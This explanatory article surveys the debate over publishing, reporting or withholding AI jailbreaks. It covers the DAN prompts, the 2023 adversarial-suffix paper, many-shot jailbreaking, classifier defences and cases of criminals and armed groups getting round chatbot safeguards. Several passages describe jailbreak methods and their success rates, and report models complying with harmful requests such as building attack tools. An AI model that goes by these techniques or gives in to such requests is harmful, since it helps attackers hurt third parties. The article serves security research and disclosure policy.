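# Posting, reporting or withholding AI jailbreaks: the disclosure debate among security practitioners

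## What a jailbreak is and how software flaws are reported

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does what its developer built safeguards to prevent. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a chemical weapon, but someone who words the request cleverly can sometimes get the help anyway. That person can then post the trick where anyone can copy it, report it privately to the company, or tell nobody. Security practitioners have disagreed about the right choice since 2022, partly applying habits from three decades of finding bugs in ordinary software that only partly suit jailbreaks.

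### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few forbidden requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave outside testers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It counted a jailbreak as universal only if one technique drew detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic also deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the harmful ones. By June 2026 it had added a lower grade, "minor", for jailbreaks that unlock only requests in this margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

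A jailbreak's breadth matters for disclosure because a narrow one limits what an attacker can do, while a published universal one lets every reader get answers to the full range of forbidden requests. "Universal" refers to the range of requests, not the range of models. The tendency of a jailbreak found on one model to work on others is called transfer.

MITRE, the American non-profit that manages the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, defines jailbreaks more broadly. Its entry *LLM Jailbreak* also covers tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which requires a copy of the model. The disclosure debate is mostly about prompts, since anyone with an account can try them.

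People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which someone turns an AI system against its user by hiding instructions in material the system reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The recruiter, who is the model's user, is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user attacks the developer's safeguards. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that many people now use his term for both. The definition from the US standards agency NIST could also cover both. It describes *prompt injection* as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a more trusted party's prompt, which fits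 a hostile user's message about as well as a doctored CV. However, NIST lists the defeat of an owner's restrictions separately, under *misuse enablement*.

Publishing a prompt injection endangers people who are using a product honestly, while any danger from publishing a jailbreak falls on third parties whom a user means to harm.

### What a developer can change after a report

When a software vendor learns of a bug, its programmers find and rewrite the faulty code. If they do this correctly, the old attack never works again. An AI developer can adjust several layers of safeguards, but none offers quite the same guarantee.

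Refusal training is the layer inside the model itself. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests and, when someone reports a jailbreak, can train it further on similar examples, but there is no faulty line of code to delete. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that fixing a flaw in a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or even redefining its purpose, and that a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states by which to judge success. More training makes a bad answer less likely, but nobody can list all the prompts that might produce one.

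Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic builds its classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. It has Claude write many sample exchanges of both kinds, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the resulting set. In Anthropic's automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, a version of Claude blocked 14% of them without classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7%, and refusals of harmless questions rose by an amount too small to be statistically significant. Anthropic generated the test prompts artificially, so the result is a poor indication of how often a patient human attacker would succeed.

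Classifiers are the easiest layer for a developer to change after a report, because the developer can add the new technique to the training samples without changing the main model. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks of releasing its model Claude Fable 5, after researchers at Amazon found a bypass. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one did. A stricter classifier can therefore disrupt honest users' work every day, whereas a good software patch takes them little more than the time to install it.

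Developers can also suspend a user's account, or ask users to verify their identity and set the safeguards accordingly. Anthropic does the latter for security professionals in its Cyber Verification Program, as it explains in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). These measures change who can question the model but don't fix the weakness, so someone with a new account can still exploit it.

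Monitoring works after the event, much like a bank's fraud department, so it is not a patch. Staff search past traffic for patterns of misuse, or investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. They can use a jailbreak report to decide what to search for, but by then the model may already have answered.

### From mailing lists to deadlines

The oldest institution in software disclosure, the Computer Emergency Response Team, dates from 1988. After a self-replicating program invaded many defence and research computers late that year, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, founded the team at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA (1988) explained that no single organisation could keep experts on every kind of machine, so the team would connect people who had the expertise. The team's coordination centre, CERT/CC, became the office that passes reports of flaws to every affected vendor.

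For some years the details of flaws circulated mainly among experts on closed lists. Bugtraq, a mailing list that opened in 1993, made them public and brought with it the practice of full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw in detail at once, whether or not a fix exists. Rauch (1999), a founder of SecurityFocus, the company that ran the list, defended the practice in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*. He argued that keeping quiet makes sense only if the honest finder is the first to find the flaw, and that attackers had often held working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) for months or years before the vendor heard anything. An administrator who knows about an unpatched flaw can at least work around it. Rauch also credited open discussion with cutting new exploits of one common programming error from ten a week to a trickle, though he gave no source for the figures.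 He conceded that published exploits reach people who will misuse them, and that it is hard to say what damage a given flaw would have done if it had stayed secret.

Opponents thought publishing flaws was obviously harmful. The security engineer Marcus Ranum told a conference in July 2000 that full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's tools (ZDNet, *CERT to disclose software flaws*). A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" (Schneier, 2001, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*).

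CERT/CC had by then taken a middle course. From October 2000 it published every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusually serious threats and for repairs that needed a change to a technical standard. It left out exploits because, in its experience, they helped few people and harmed many. CERT/CC (2000) explained that it set a deadline because, without a dependable route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they must go public to make the vendor act.

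In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that a flaw hurts a vendor's customers much more than it hurts the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem and spends money on it only when the publicity gets bad. By his account, companies ignored private reports and sometimes threatened the researchers with legal action. When researchers announced a flaw without details, companies dismissed it as theoretical. Companies released patches once researchers published the full details. Schneier accepted that giving vendors advance notice was a good idea, but only while the threat of full disclosure remained.

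Coordinated disclosure is built around that head start. The finder first reports a flaw privately, then publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, called an embargo, which is meant to protect users while the vendor works. An older term, "responsible disclosure", is still used. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes the two by who sets the timeline. Under "responsible" disclosure the reporter announces a timeline and the vendor adapts, while under coordinated disclosure they negotiate one, sometimes through a third party.

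Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set vendors a 90-day deadline for fixes. Its researchers had let vendors choose the timing for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and others never came (Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws the team reported. This is good evidence that deadlines speed up the repair of the flaws they apply to, but weaker evidence that they make software safer overall, because Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline.

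The embargo is shrinking because AI has made it much more likely that someone else will independently find the same flaw. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero will publish flaws 60 days after reporting them, starting in February 2027, and 30 days after, starting in January 2028. In January 2027, Anthropic will cut its own window for flaws that its models find in other people's software from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Both policies concern software bugs, but the reasoning behind them, that an embargo protects people only while nobody else has found the flaw, also applies to jailbreaks.

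Two other practices developed to encourage private reporting. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws to the developer. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in its test with the ten questions. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith, and it addresses the legal threats that Schneier described. Governments also came to support orderly reporting. By 2017 the US Justice Department had issued legal guidelines for organisations that wanted to set up a reporting process, according to CyberScoop. But *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that none of the ten American state bills it reviewed on advanced AI included a safe harbour for security research that uses an AI model.

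### The three choices

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes options ranging from telling no one to telling everyone. A person who has a jailbreak has three main options: withholding it, reporting it or posting it.

Posting a jailbreak is full disclosure. Others can then reproduce and confirm it, customers learn what the product will do, and the developer comes under pressure to act. Malicious users learn the jailbreak at the same time. A finder can reduce this risk by publishing only part of the finding, for example that a bypass exists and what it unlocks, without the prompt.

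Reporting a flaw gives the developer time to fix it. The finder may publish when an embargo ends, or the developer may ask the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal specified information. If the finder signs, the public may never hear of the flaw.

Some people who find a flaw tell no one, not even the developer, and hope that no attacker will discover it. CERT/CC observes that data on the results of this choice are hard to get because the flaws are, by definition, hidden. Any comparison of posting, reporting and withholding is therefore biased towards cases that someone eventually made public.

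### The assumptions behind coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure depends on four conditions that ordinary software mostly meets. Cattell and colleagues doubted that AI models meet them well enough, and proposed a separate process for reporting AI flaws of every kind. FLARE-AI also proposes such a process.

Software flaw reporting depends on one vendor being responsible for the fix. Project Zero sends each report to whoever develops the fix, but a jailbreak may work on models from several competing companies, none of which can fix the others' products. The flaw also has to be reproducible, and Silvanovich says Project Zero's deadlines assume that it is. A language model may answer a prompt on one attempt and refuse it on the next, and Cattell and colleagues note that users cannot see when a developer changes the version behind a chatbot. An outsider whose jailbreak stops working may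 therefore be unable to tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or the model happened to refuse that time.

The fix also has to last. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an old attack on databases, by keeping commands and data strictly separate, but David C doubts that anyone will ever do the same for prompt injection. Jailbreaks look no easier to fix, since a new wording may get past a classifier trained on the old one, and Anthropic considers a fully robust model "probably impossible". This difficulty is central to Michael Bargury's case for sharing attack prompts like malware samples.

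Finally, users have to be able and willing to install the fix. Willis (2025) wrote for Project Zero that, for the end user, a flaw is fixed only once the update is on their device. Users of a hosted chatbot don't have to install anything, because the developer changes its own servers. But when people run a model on their own machines, the person who would have to install stronger safeguards may be the one trying to get around them.

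## The "Do Anything Now" prompts: open posting and the evidence on copying

The first famous ChatGPT jailbreak was posted directly to a public forum, where any reader could copy it. In December 2022, within weeks of the chatbot's release, a 22-year-old college student got it to answer as an alter ego called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". DAN gave an opinion on Hitler of a kind ChatGPT normally declined to give, and a screenshot of the answer appeared on Reddit, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Kotaku credits an early version of the prompt to the Reddit user walkerspider, while Neowin's *ChatGPT Reddit users create DAN* credits several users.

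Hundreds of people went on to share and revise prompts of this kind. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way.

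Most people posting jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept working on their prompts for more than 100 days. The busiest, on Discord, shared 36 over about eight months and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The prompts also grew longer over the year, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released more secure versions of ChatGPT, which suggests users were reworking them in response.

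Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by similarity of wording. The family that included the original DAN prompt spread most widely. It first appears in their data on Reddit on 8 January 2023, so they missed its first weeks. About a month later, variants had reached other Reddit forums and Discord. It stopped spreading after October. Most families were small and lasted 42 days on average, while the larger ones lasted 208.

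Jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites about 23 days later. From September 2023, more than three quarters of new jailbreaks came from these websites. Some users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model on these sites, so visitors did not need to copy and paste it.

One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked others not to repost them where OpenAI might notice. This was a compromise between posting and withholding, much like the closed mailing lists that came before Bugtraq, except that these users wanted to keep the flaw working.

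### How well the prompts worked, and OpenAI's response

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families on six models. They used 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time, from malware to legal advice, and asked each question five times with each prompt. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, 69% with an average jailbreak and 99.8% with the best one. The increase was much larger for questions about illegal activity, from 5% without a jailbreak to 52% with an average one and 100% with the best.

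The prompts also worked well on four models from other developers. People had written most of the prompts for ChatGPT, but the best one for each of these models got answers to at least 91% of the questions.

The evidence of OpenAI's response comes mainly from how later versions of the model behaved. Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. The November model refused even to add one and one when the question came with a jailbreak, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak prompts themselves.

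That safeguard was easy to get around. The most effective prompt worked 48% of the time on the November version, and 86% of the time after the researchers changed a tenth of its words. Three lesser-known prompts still worked more than 80% of the time without changes. Two of the three came from Discord, which fits the idea that prompts work for longer when they are kept quiet, but three prompts are far too few to confirm it.

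Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. The tests used frozen versions of the models from March 2023, so they do not show that the oldest prompt still worked on the live chatbot after 240 days. The June result is better evidence of a slow response, because it shows that OpenAI had barely reduced the success of public jailbreaks half a year after DAN appeared.

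The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, three other developers and FlowGPT, the largest of the prompt-sharing websites, but when they submitted the paper only one developer, LMSYS, had acknowledged the report. They also published the whole collection of jailbreaks, arguing that developers would build stronger safeguards if they knew about the problem. The prompts were already public, so a determined person could have found most of them anyway, but the release put them all in one place.

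These success rates are out of date. In 2023, the best of three filters that Shen and colleagues tried reduced the average success rate by only nine percentage points, whereas Anthropic's later classifiers blocked most of the jailbreaks in its own test. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, also found progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that jailbreaking the best-protected models requires longer and more sophisticated attacks for certain kinds of malicious request, with a 40-fold difference in one comparison. The improvement is uneven, however, and a jailbreak that fails on a question about biological weapons may still work on one about fraud.

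### The copycat argument

The main objection to posting a jailbreak is that someone will copy it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe because malicious people could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. Their worry applies to any collection of working prompts, including the public library kept by the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator. A severity scale that Anthropic and other companies drew up in 2026 reflects the same concern by scoring public techniques as more severe.

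The strong form of the argument is that a posted jailbreak gives unskilled people an ability they lacked. For that to be true, the post has to reach someone who could not have got past the safeguards alone, and the model's answers have to let that person do more harm than they otherwise could. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) calls the extra harm "uplift".

There is some evidence that jailbreaks can help unskilled people. *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (Cato Networks, 2025) describes how a researcher at the security company, who had never written malware, got ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek to produce a program that steals passwords from Chrome. But he devised the jailbreak himself and had a security company's support, so the demonstration is weak evidence of what a stranger would do with a prompt found on Reddit. Cato also sells protection against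 such attacks.

### Armed groups and criminals who jailbreak models

Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They said that both main factions had set up AI units and used chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to plan attacks and improve explosives, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The chatbots sometimes refused, but trained users could get around the refusals and switched accounts if a company blocked one.

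Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders in person how to jailbreak the models. One session drew 30 to 50 people. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the trainers brought laptops with encryption software and tools for hiding the user's location. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Islamic State has reportedly offered such training since 2023. When a model refused a request, users could ask the trainers for help.

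This is strong evidence that terrorists jailbreak models, but much weaker evidence that they copy public posts. Juelich thinks the knowledge spreads by the same routes as weapons and drone skills. The trainers may have originally learned their methods from Reddit, but the published accounts of the interviews do not trace them back that far.

The study also does not measure uplift, test the latest safeguards, or claim that AI made possible any attack that the group could not otherwise have carried out. ADF Magazine adds that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so most of what they saw involved models that are now at least two years old.

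In May 2026 the security company Trend Micro found the exposed working files of a Russian-speaking fraudster who posed as an American patriot on his Telegram channel, which had about 17,000 subscribers. Its report, *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, describes him as low-skilled. Over several sessions he wore down the safeguards of Google's Gemini, which then helped him run the channel and guess passwords. He broke into 29 website administrator accounts and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet, though Trend Micro saw only limited financial gains. Nothing in the files shows that he had copied a public jailbreak.

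Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* covers more attackers, apparently including the same man. Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, collected logs of the prompts that attackers had typed into AI tools and found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most attackers just told the model that they had permission, and it usually complied. One operator with little understanding of programming got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and the model started to object only after it supplied the basic functions. The sample leans towards careless attackers, since Talos could study only those who left their logs behind. The finding still undercuts the copycat argument, because people who can get help just by asking don't need a posted jailbreak.

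An attacker can also rely on persistence instead of a ready-made prompt. After an attacker stole about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, researchers at Oasis Security recovered logs of the attacker's conversations with Claude. Their account, *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico*, describes repeated jailbreak attempts and steadily refined prompts.

Misuse of AI does not always involve a jailbreak. VentureBeat, citing Bloomberg, reports that Russian-speaking hackers used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries, but that alone does not show that they had to bypass any safeguards.

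### Trading and copying on criminal forums

The closest thing to proof of copying comes from a Russian-language crime forum. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, follows a user called Trim, who posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude in March 2026 to build a reputation. In June he came back with an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites, which had Claude at its core. He said that he had based part of it on a leaked copy of the hidden instructions that Anthropic gives its Fable 5 model. (Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, dates the first post to 31 March, where Maor has 13 March.)

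Maor, who works for Cato, writes that other forum members confirmed Trim's techniques and built on them, but he describes only one example, a detailed technical reply. That is good evidence that criminals read and discuss each other's jailbreaks, but it does not show that an unskilled reader used the guide to attack someone. If Trim was telling the truth about the leaked instructions, he used material that someone else had exposed for criminal purposes, although such instructions are not themselves a jailbreak.

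Other criminals sell jailbreaks or give them away. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) quotes a forum user who said cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram. On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5, another user claimed to have bypassed its restrictions and shared the complete jailbreak file with the forum. ZeroFox, which monitors such forums for its clients, recorded these claims without testing them, and people who sell jailbreaks have an incentive to exaggerate.

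Sellers in this market often seem to exaggerate. The security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of one "hacker AI" service, as reported in Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). The service had over 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid. They got a freely available model from the French company Mistral, instructed to pretend it had no restrictions. The advertised attack functions did not exist, and the model mostly summarised public articles.

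Other services do offer a way around safeguards. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd reports ThreatDown researchers' finding that Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot aimed at criminals, resells jailbroken access to Grok. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, describes a rival, Luciferus, that can generate malware.

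Some criminals pay, which suggests that they either cannot use free public jailbreaks or find them too unreliable. It also shows how little skill a buyer needs once someone else has done the jailbreaking. Even so, Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that only a limited number of criminals had built generative AI into their tools.

### Replies to the copycat argument

One reply is that developers also read public posts and soon block what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. In 2023, however, the June version of GPT-3.5 was almost as easy to jailbreak as the March version. Developers can now respond faster by retraining a classifier, as Anthropic did within three weeks of Fable 5's release. But three weeks is plenty of time for an attacker who wants one set of instructions, because the jailbreak needs to work only once.

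Another reply is that many posted jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Shen and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of their questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak and 90% with one, partly because some prompts led the model to role-play instead of doing the task. One family of prompts produced answers full of swearing, including some useless advice about joint pain.

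On dangerous subjects, however, the same collection of prompts greatly increased the number of answers. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it addressed the question with specifics, whether or not the specifics were right. A copycat may therefore have received a detailed but wrong answer, and unskilled copycats would be the least able to tell. Talos saw something similar in its logs, where novices produced malicious programs that technically worked but could do little to improve them.

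Defenders of posting also say that capable attackers find their own jailbreaks. The logs from Mexico support this, and the case of Trend Micro's fraudster suggests that some less capable attackers do too. Those who fail can buy access or switch to a model without safeguards, as some attackers in Talos's logs did. A posted jailbreak therefore probably adds little to what ordinary cybercriminals can already get.

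The reply is weaker where safeguards are strongest. If a jailbreak for questions about biological weapons takes experts a long time to find, someone who posts it gives away work that most readers could not have done. The criminal cases do not provide evidence on this, since they involve hacking and fraud, and Boko Haram's use of AI has not gone beyond conventional weapons. But some former members told Juelich they were open to mass-casualty weapons, so it would be rash to assume that nobody would try.

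Blocking posted prompts one at a time may not be enough either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models tested. They leave out the details, so it is hard to judge how much skill the search required. But if the techniques are already public, adding one more post or taking down an old one makes little difference to the safety of those two models. Their developers would need safeguards that recognise a harmful request however the user combines the known techniques.

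## The 2023 adversarial-suffix paper: warning developers, then publishing in full

While Reddit users were still trading versions of DAN, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) warned developers before publishing almost everything they had. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* showed that an automated search could produce a virtually unlimited supply of text strings that defeated models' safeguards, and that strings found on one model often worked on others. Most of the team worked at Carnegie Mellon University or the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco.

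### A few days' warning

Before publishing, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They gave no dates, but Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times article *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* that they had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". He did not mention Meta. The paper came out on Thursday 27 July, so the companies had a few days at most. CERT/CC gave software vendors 45 days, and Project Zero gave them 90.

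The researchers released the paper, the code for running the search, a set of harmful test requests and a website with sample exchanges. The paper quotes only fragments of the strings, and Metz reports that the team held some back to limit misuse. But the New York Times printed one of the strings, and anyone able to run the code could make more, so holding back the rest protected only against people who would copy a string but could not run the code.

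On the project's website, Zou and colleagues explained why they thought it right to disclose the research "in full". They said the technique was simple, similar ones had already been published, and any dedicated team would eventually find it. Handwritten jailbreaks were also widely available, so they thought disclosure would add little harm for now. They expected the danger to grow as companies let models act on their own, and wanted people to understand the weakness before then.

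Zico Kolter, one of the Carnegie Mellon professors on the team, defended the release again that December. In his talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Kolter, 2023), he conceded that a chatbot's unreliable tutorial on hot-wiring a car was no great threat. He was more worried about prompt injection, and he thought people building products on these models needed to know how fragile the safeguards were.

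Such a short warning is easier to defend if no fix exists, and the researchers doubted that developers could ever fully patch the weakness. But another week or two would have given companies time to block the known strings, which is much faster than retraining a model.

### Transfer and the problem of whom to warn

The team ran its search on small, openly available models built on Meta's Llama, then pasted the resulting strings into commercial chatbots. When they tried several strings on each of 388 harmful requests, at least one worked for 87% on GPT-3.5, 66% on Google's PaLM 2, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. Without a string, none of these models complied with more than 8% of the requests.

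Transfer on this scale makes coordinated disclosure difficult, because a string that one company had blocked might still work on another's model, and publication exposed all the companies on the same day. The strings also worked on several open models, including Falcon and Pythia, whose developers are not among the four that the team said it had warned. Meta was warned, but it could not replace the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also could not stop anyone from using an open model to prepare an attack on their closed ones.

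Such strings may no longer transfer so easily from one model to another. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings made on a small Qwen model as prompt injections. They worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but largely failed on other model families, where the highest success rate was 8%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zou and colleagues had suspected that their own figures for OpenAI's models were inflated, because one of the models they used to find the strings had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

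Handwritten DAN prompts also often worked on models other than the ones they were written for, so someone who finds a jailbreak cannot tell which companies to warn without testing their models. In 2023, that person had to contact each affected company separately because proposals for a shared reporting channel came later.

### What the companies blocked

The companies made few commitments in their first public replies. Anthropic told Metz that it was researching ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". OpenAI thanked the researchers for telling it, and Google pointed to the guardrails it had already built into its chatbot, Bard.

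The few days' notice does not seem to have protected ChatGPT. On the day of publication Simon Willison tried one of the published strings on it, and his post *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* records that it worked exactly as described. Developers did later update their chatbots against the reported strings, according to Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*

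Kolter thought this amounted to very little. The companies seemed to him to have only added a filter for the exact string that appeared in the press, probably because so many people were trying it. Around October 2023, the team's attacks stopped working on ChatGPT for a while. The chatbot would begin an answer, then refuse to continue. Kolter guessed, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had added a second model to check the answers and then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use. By December, he was able to get the hot-wiring tutorial live on stage at the first attempt.

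Blocking the published strings was still worth doing because it stopped people who had copied one from a newspaper, but it didn't stop people who could run the code. Bruce Schneier had made the same point in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) when the paper came out, writing that OpenAI could patch the example, but "there are infinitely more where that came from".

### Anthropic publishes a jailbreak of its own

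In April 2024 Anthropic announced a jailbreak that its own researchers had found. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a weakness that came with the much longer inputs newer models could accept. It affected other companies' models as well as Claude. Before publishing, Anthropic shared the details in confidence with academics and competing developers. It did not say how much notice it gave them, or whether its competitors had fixed their models by the time it published.

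Unlike Zou and colleagues, Anthropic could work on its own product before anyone outside knew of the flaw. Training Claude to refuse such prompts only delayed the jailbreak, since a longer prompt still got through. Checking and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the jailbreak's success rate from 61% to 2%. Limiting input length would have ended the problem, but Anthropic did not want to take a useful feature away from every customer.

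Anthropic published partly because it could not fully solve the problem and hoped other researchers would help. It also wanted developers to get used to sharing such findings with one another. Because the technique was simple, Anthropic expected someone else to find it soon, if nobody had already. It did not think the models of the day posed "truly catastrophic risks", and wanted the work on defences done before later models did.

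This was close to coordinated disclosure, except that the same company found the flaw, partly fixed it and chose when to publish. Anthropic could publish once Claude was better protected, even if its competitors' models were not, though its advance briefing made this less unfair.

The last of Anthropic's reasons applies less well now, as does Zou and colleagues' claim that the added harm was small for the time being. By 2025 Anthropic was building classifiers specifically to keep Claude from helping with CBRN weapons. An argument about the models of 2023 or early 2024 is therefore not enough on its own to justify publishing a universal jailbreak today.

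### Would someone else have found it?

Both teams expected others to find their technique soon anyway, a version of the argument that Rauch had made for full disclosure in 1999.

The 2023 paper contains evidence against its own claim. It notes that earlier attempts to attack these models automatically had mostly failed. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, two of its authors, had worked on one of those attempts earlier that year. The specialists' failures make it hard to be confident that criminals were about to succeed.

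The attack in the 2023 paper was only a modest change to a method that other researchers had published in 2020. Zou and colleagues suspected that nobody had managed it sooner partly because earlier work had concentrated on easier targets, such as programs that sort text into categories. Once millions of people were using chatbots, many more researchers had a reason to try. It seems likely that someone else would have found the attack within a year or two, but delaying publication by a few weeks would probably not have hurt defenders.

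Anthropic's prediction had more support, since researchers had already studied shorter versions of its jailbreak and long inputs were attracting a lot of attention. Neither prediction can be checked now, because once the jailbreaks were published, there was no way to find out how long others would have taken to discover them independently.

### What defenders gained

The scientific case for publication is that researchers need a strong attack to test whether a defence works, and need the same attack to compare defences. In this case, work on defences followed quickly. Science News reports that by 1 September 2023, five weeks after publication, Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and colleagues had posted a filter that detected the adversarial suffixes because they looked like gibberish. Five days later, a Harvard group offered a method that guaranteed protection against text added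 to a short request, although it was slow on long ones. By 23 October, another Maryland researcher, Sicheng Zhu, and his colleagues had found a way past filters that detect gibberish.

The pace helped attackers as well as defenders, but it also let researchers learn within weeks that the filter was not enough. If the method had stayed secret, a company might have relied on such a filter for much longer.

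Researchers later built shared tests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one, JailbreakBench, which collects attacks and defences so that researchers can measure them in the same way. Its creators gave their results to leading AI companies before releasing the benchmark. They argued that malicious users could already get the code for most attacks, and that developers could use the collected prompts to train safer models.

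Having a standard attack also made some researchers complacent. Many tested new defences on old prompts, or ran the 2023 attack without adapting it to the defence they were testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with more effort and broke most of them over 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. By then Nasr worked at OpenAI and Carlini at Anthropic, two of the companies that had received the warning in 2023. They published their methods too, arguing that secrecy would leave people relying on defences that only looked safe.

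Early studies, including the 2023 paper, also left the field with a poor measure of success, since they relied largely on checking answers for certain phrases. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compared a check of this kind with one that used another AI model to assess the meaning of the answers, and found that the phrase check greatly overstated how often the attack worked. The study also found that the attack succeeded less often on larger models, though it tested only three open models, all fairly small.

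The scientific benefit is much smaller for papers that only improve on a known attack. According to a 2025 essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site run by a machine-learning conference, most jailbreak papers now raise a success rate by a few percentage points without revealing any new weakness, and researchers still test defences with the original 2023 attack instead of its slightly better successors. The case for Zou and colleagues' release does not cover such papers, because defenders learn almost nothing from them while attackers get a better tool.

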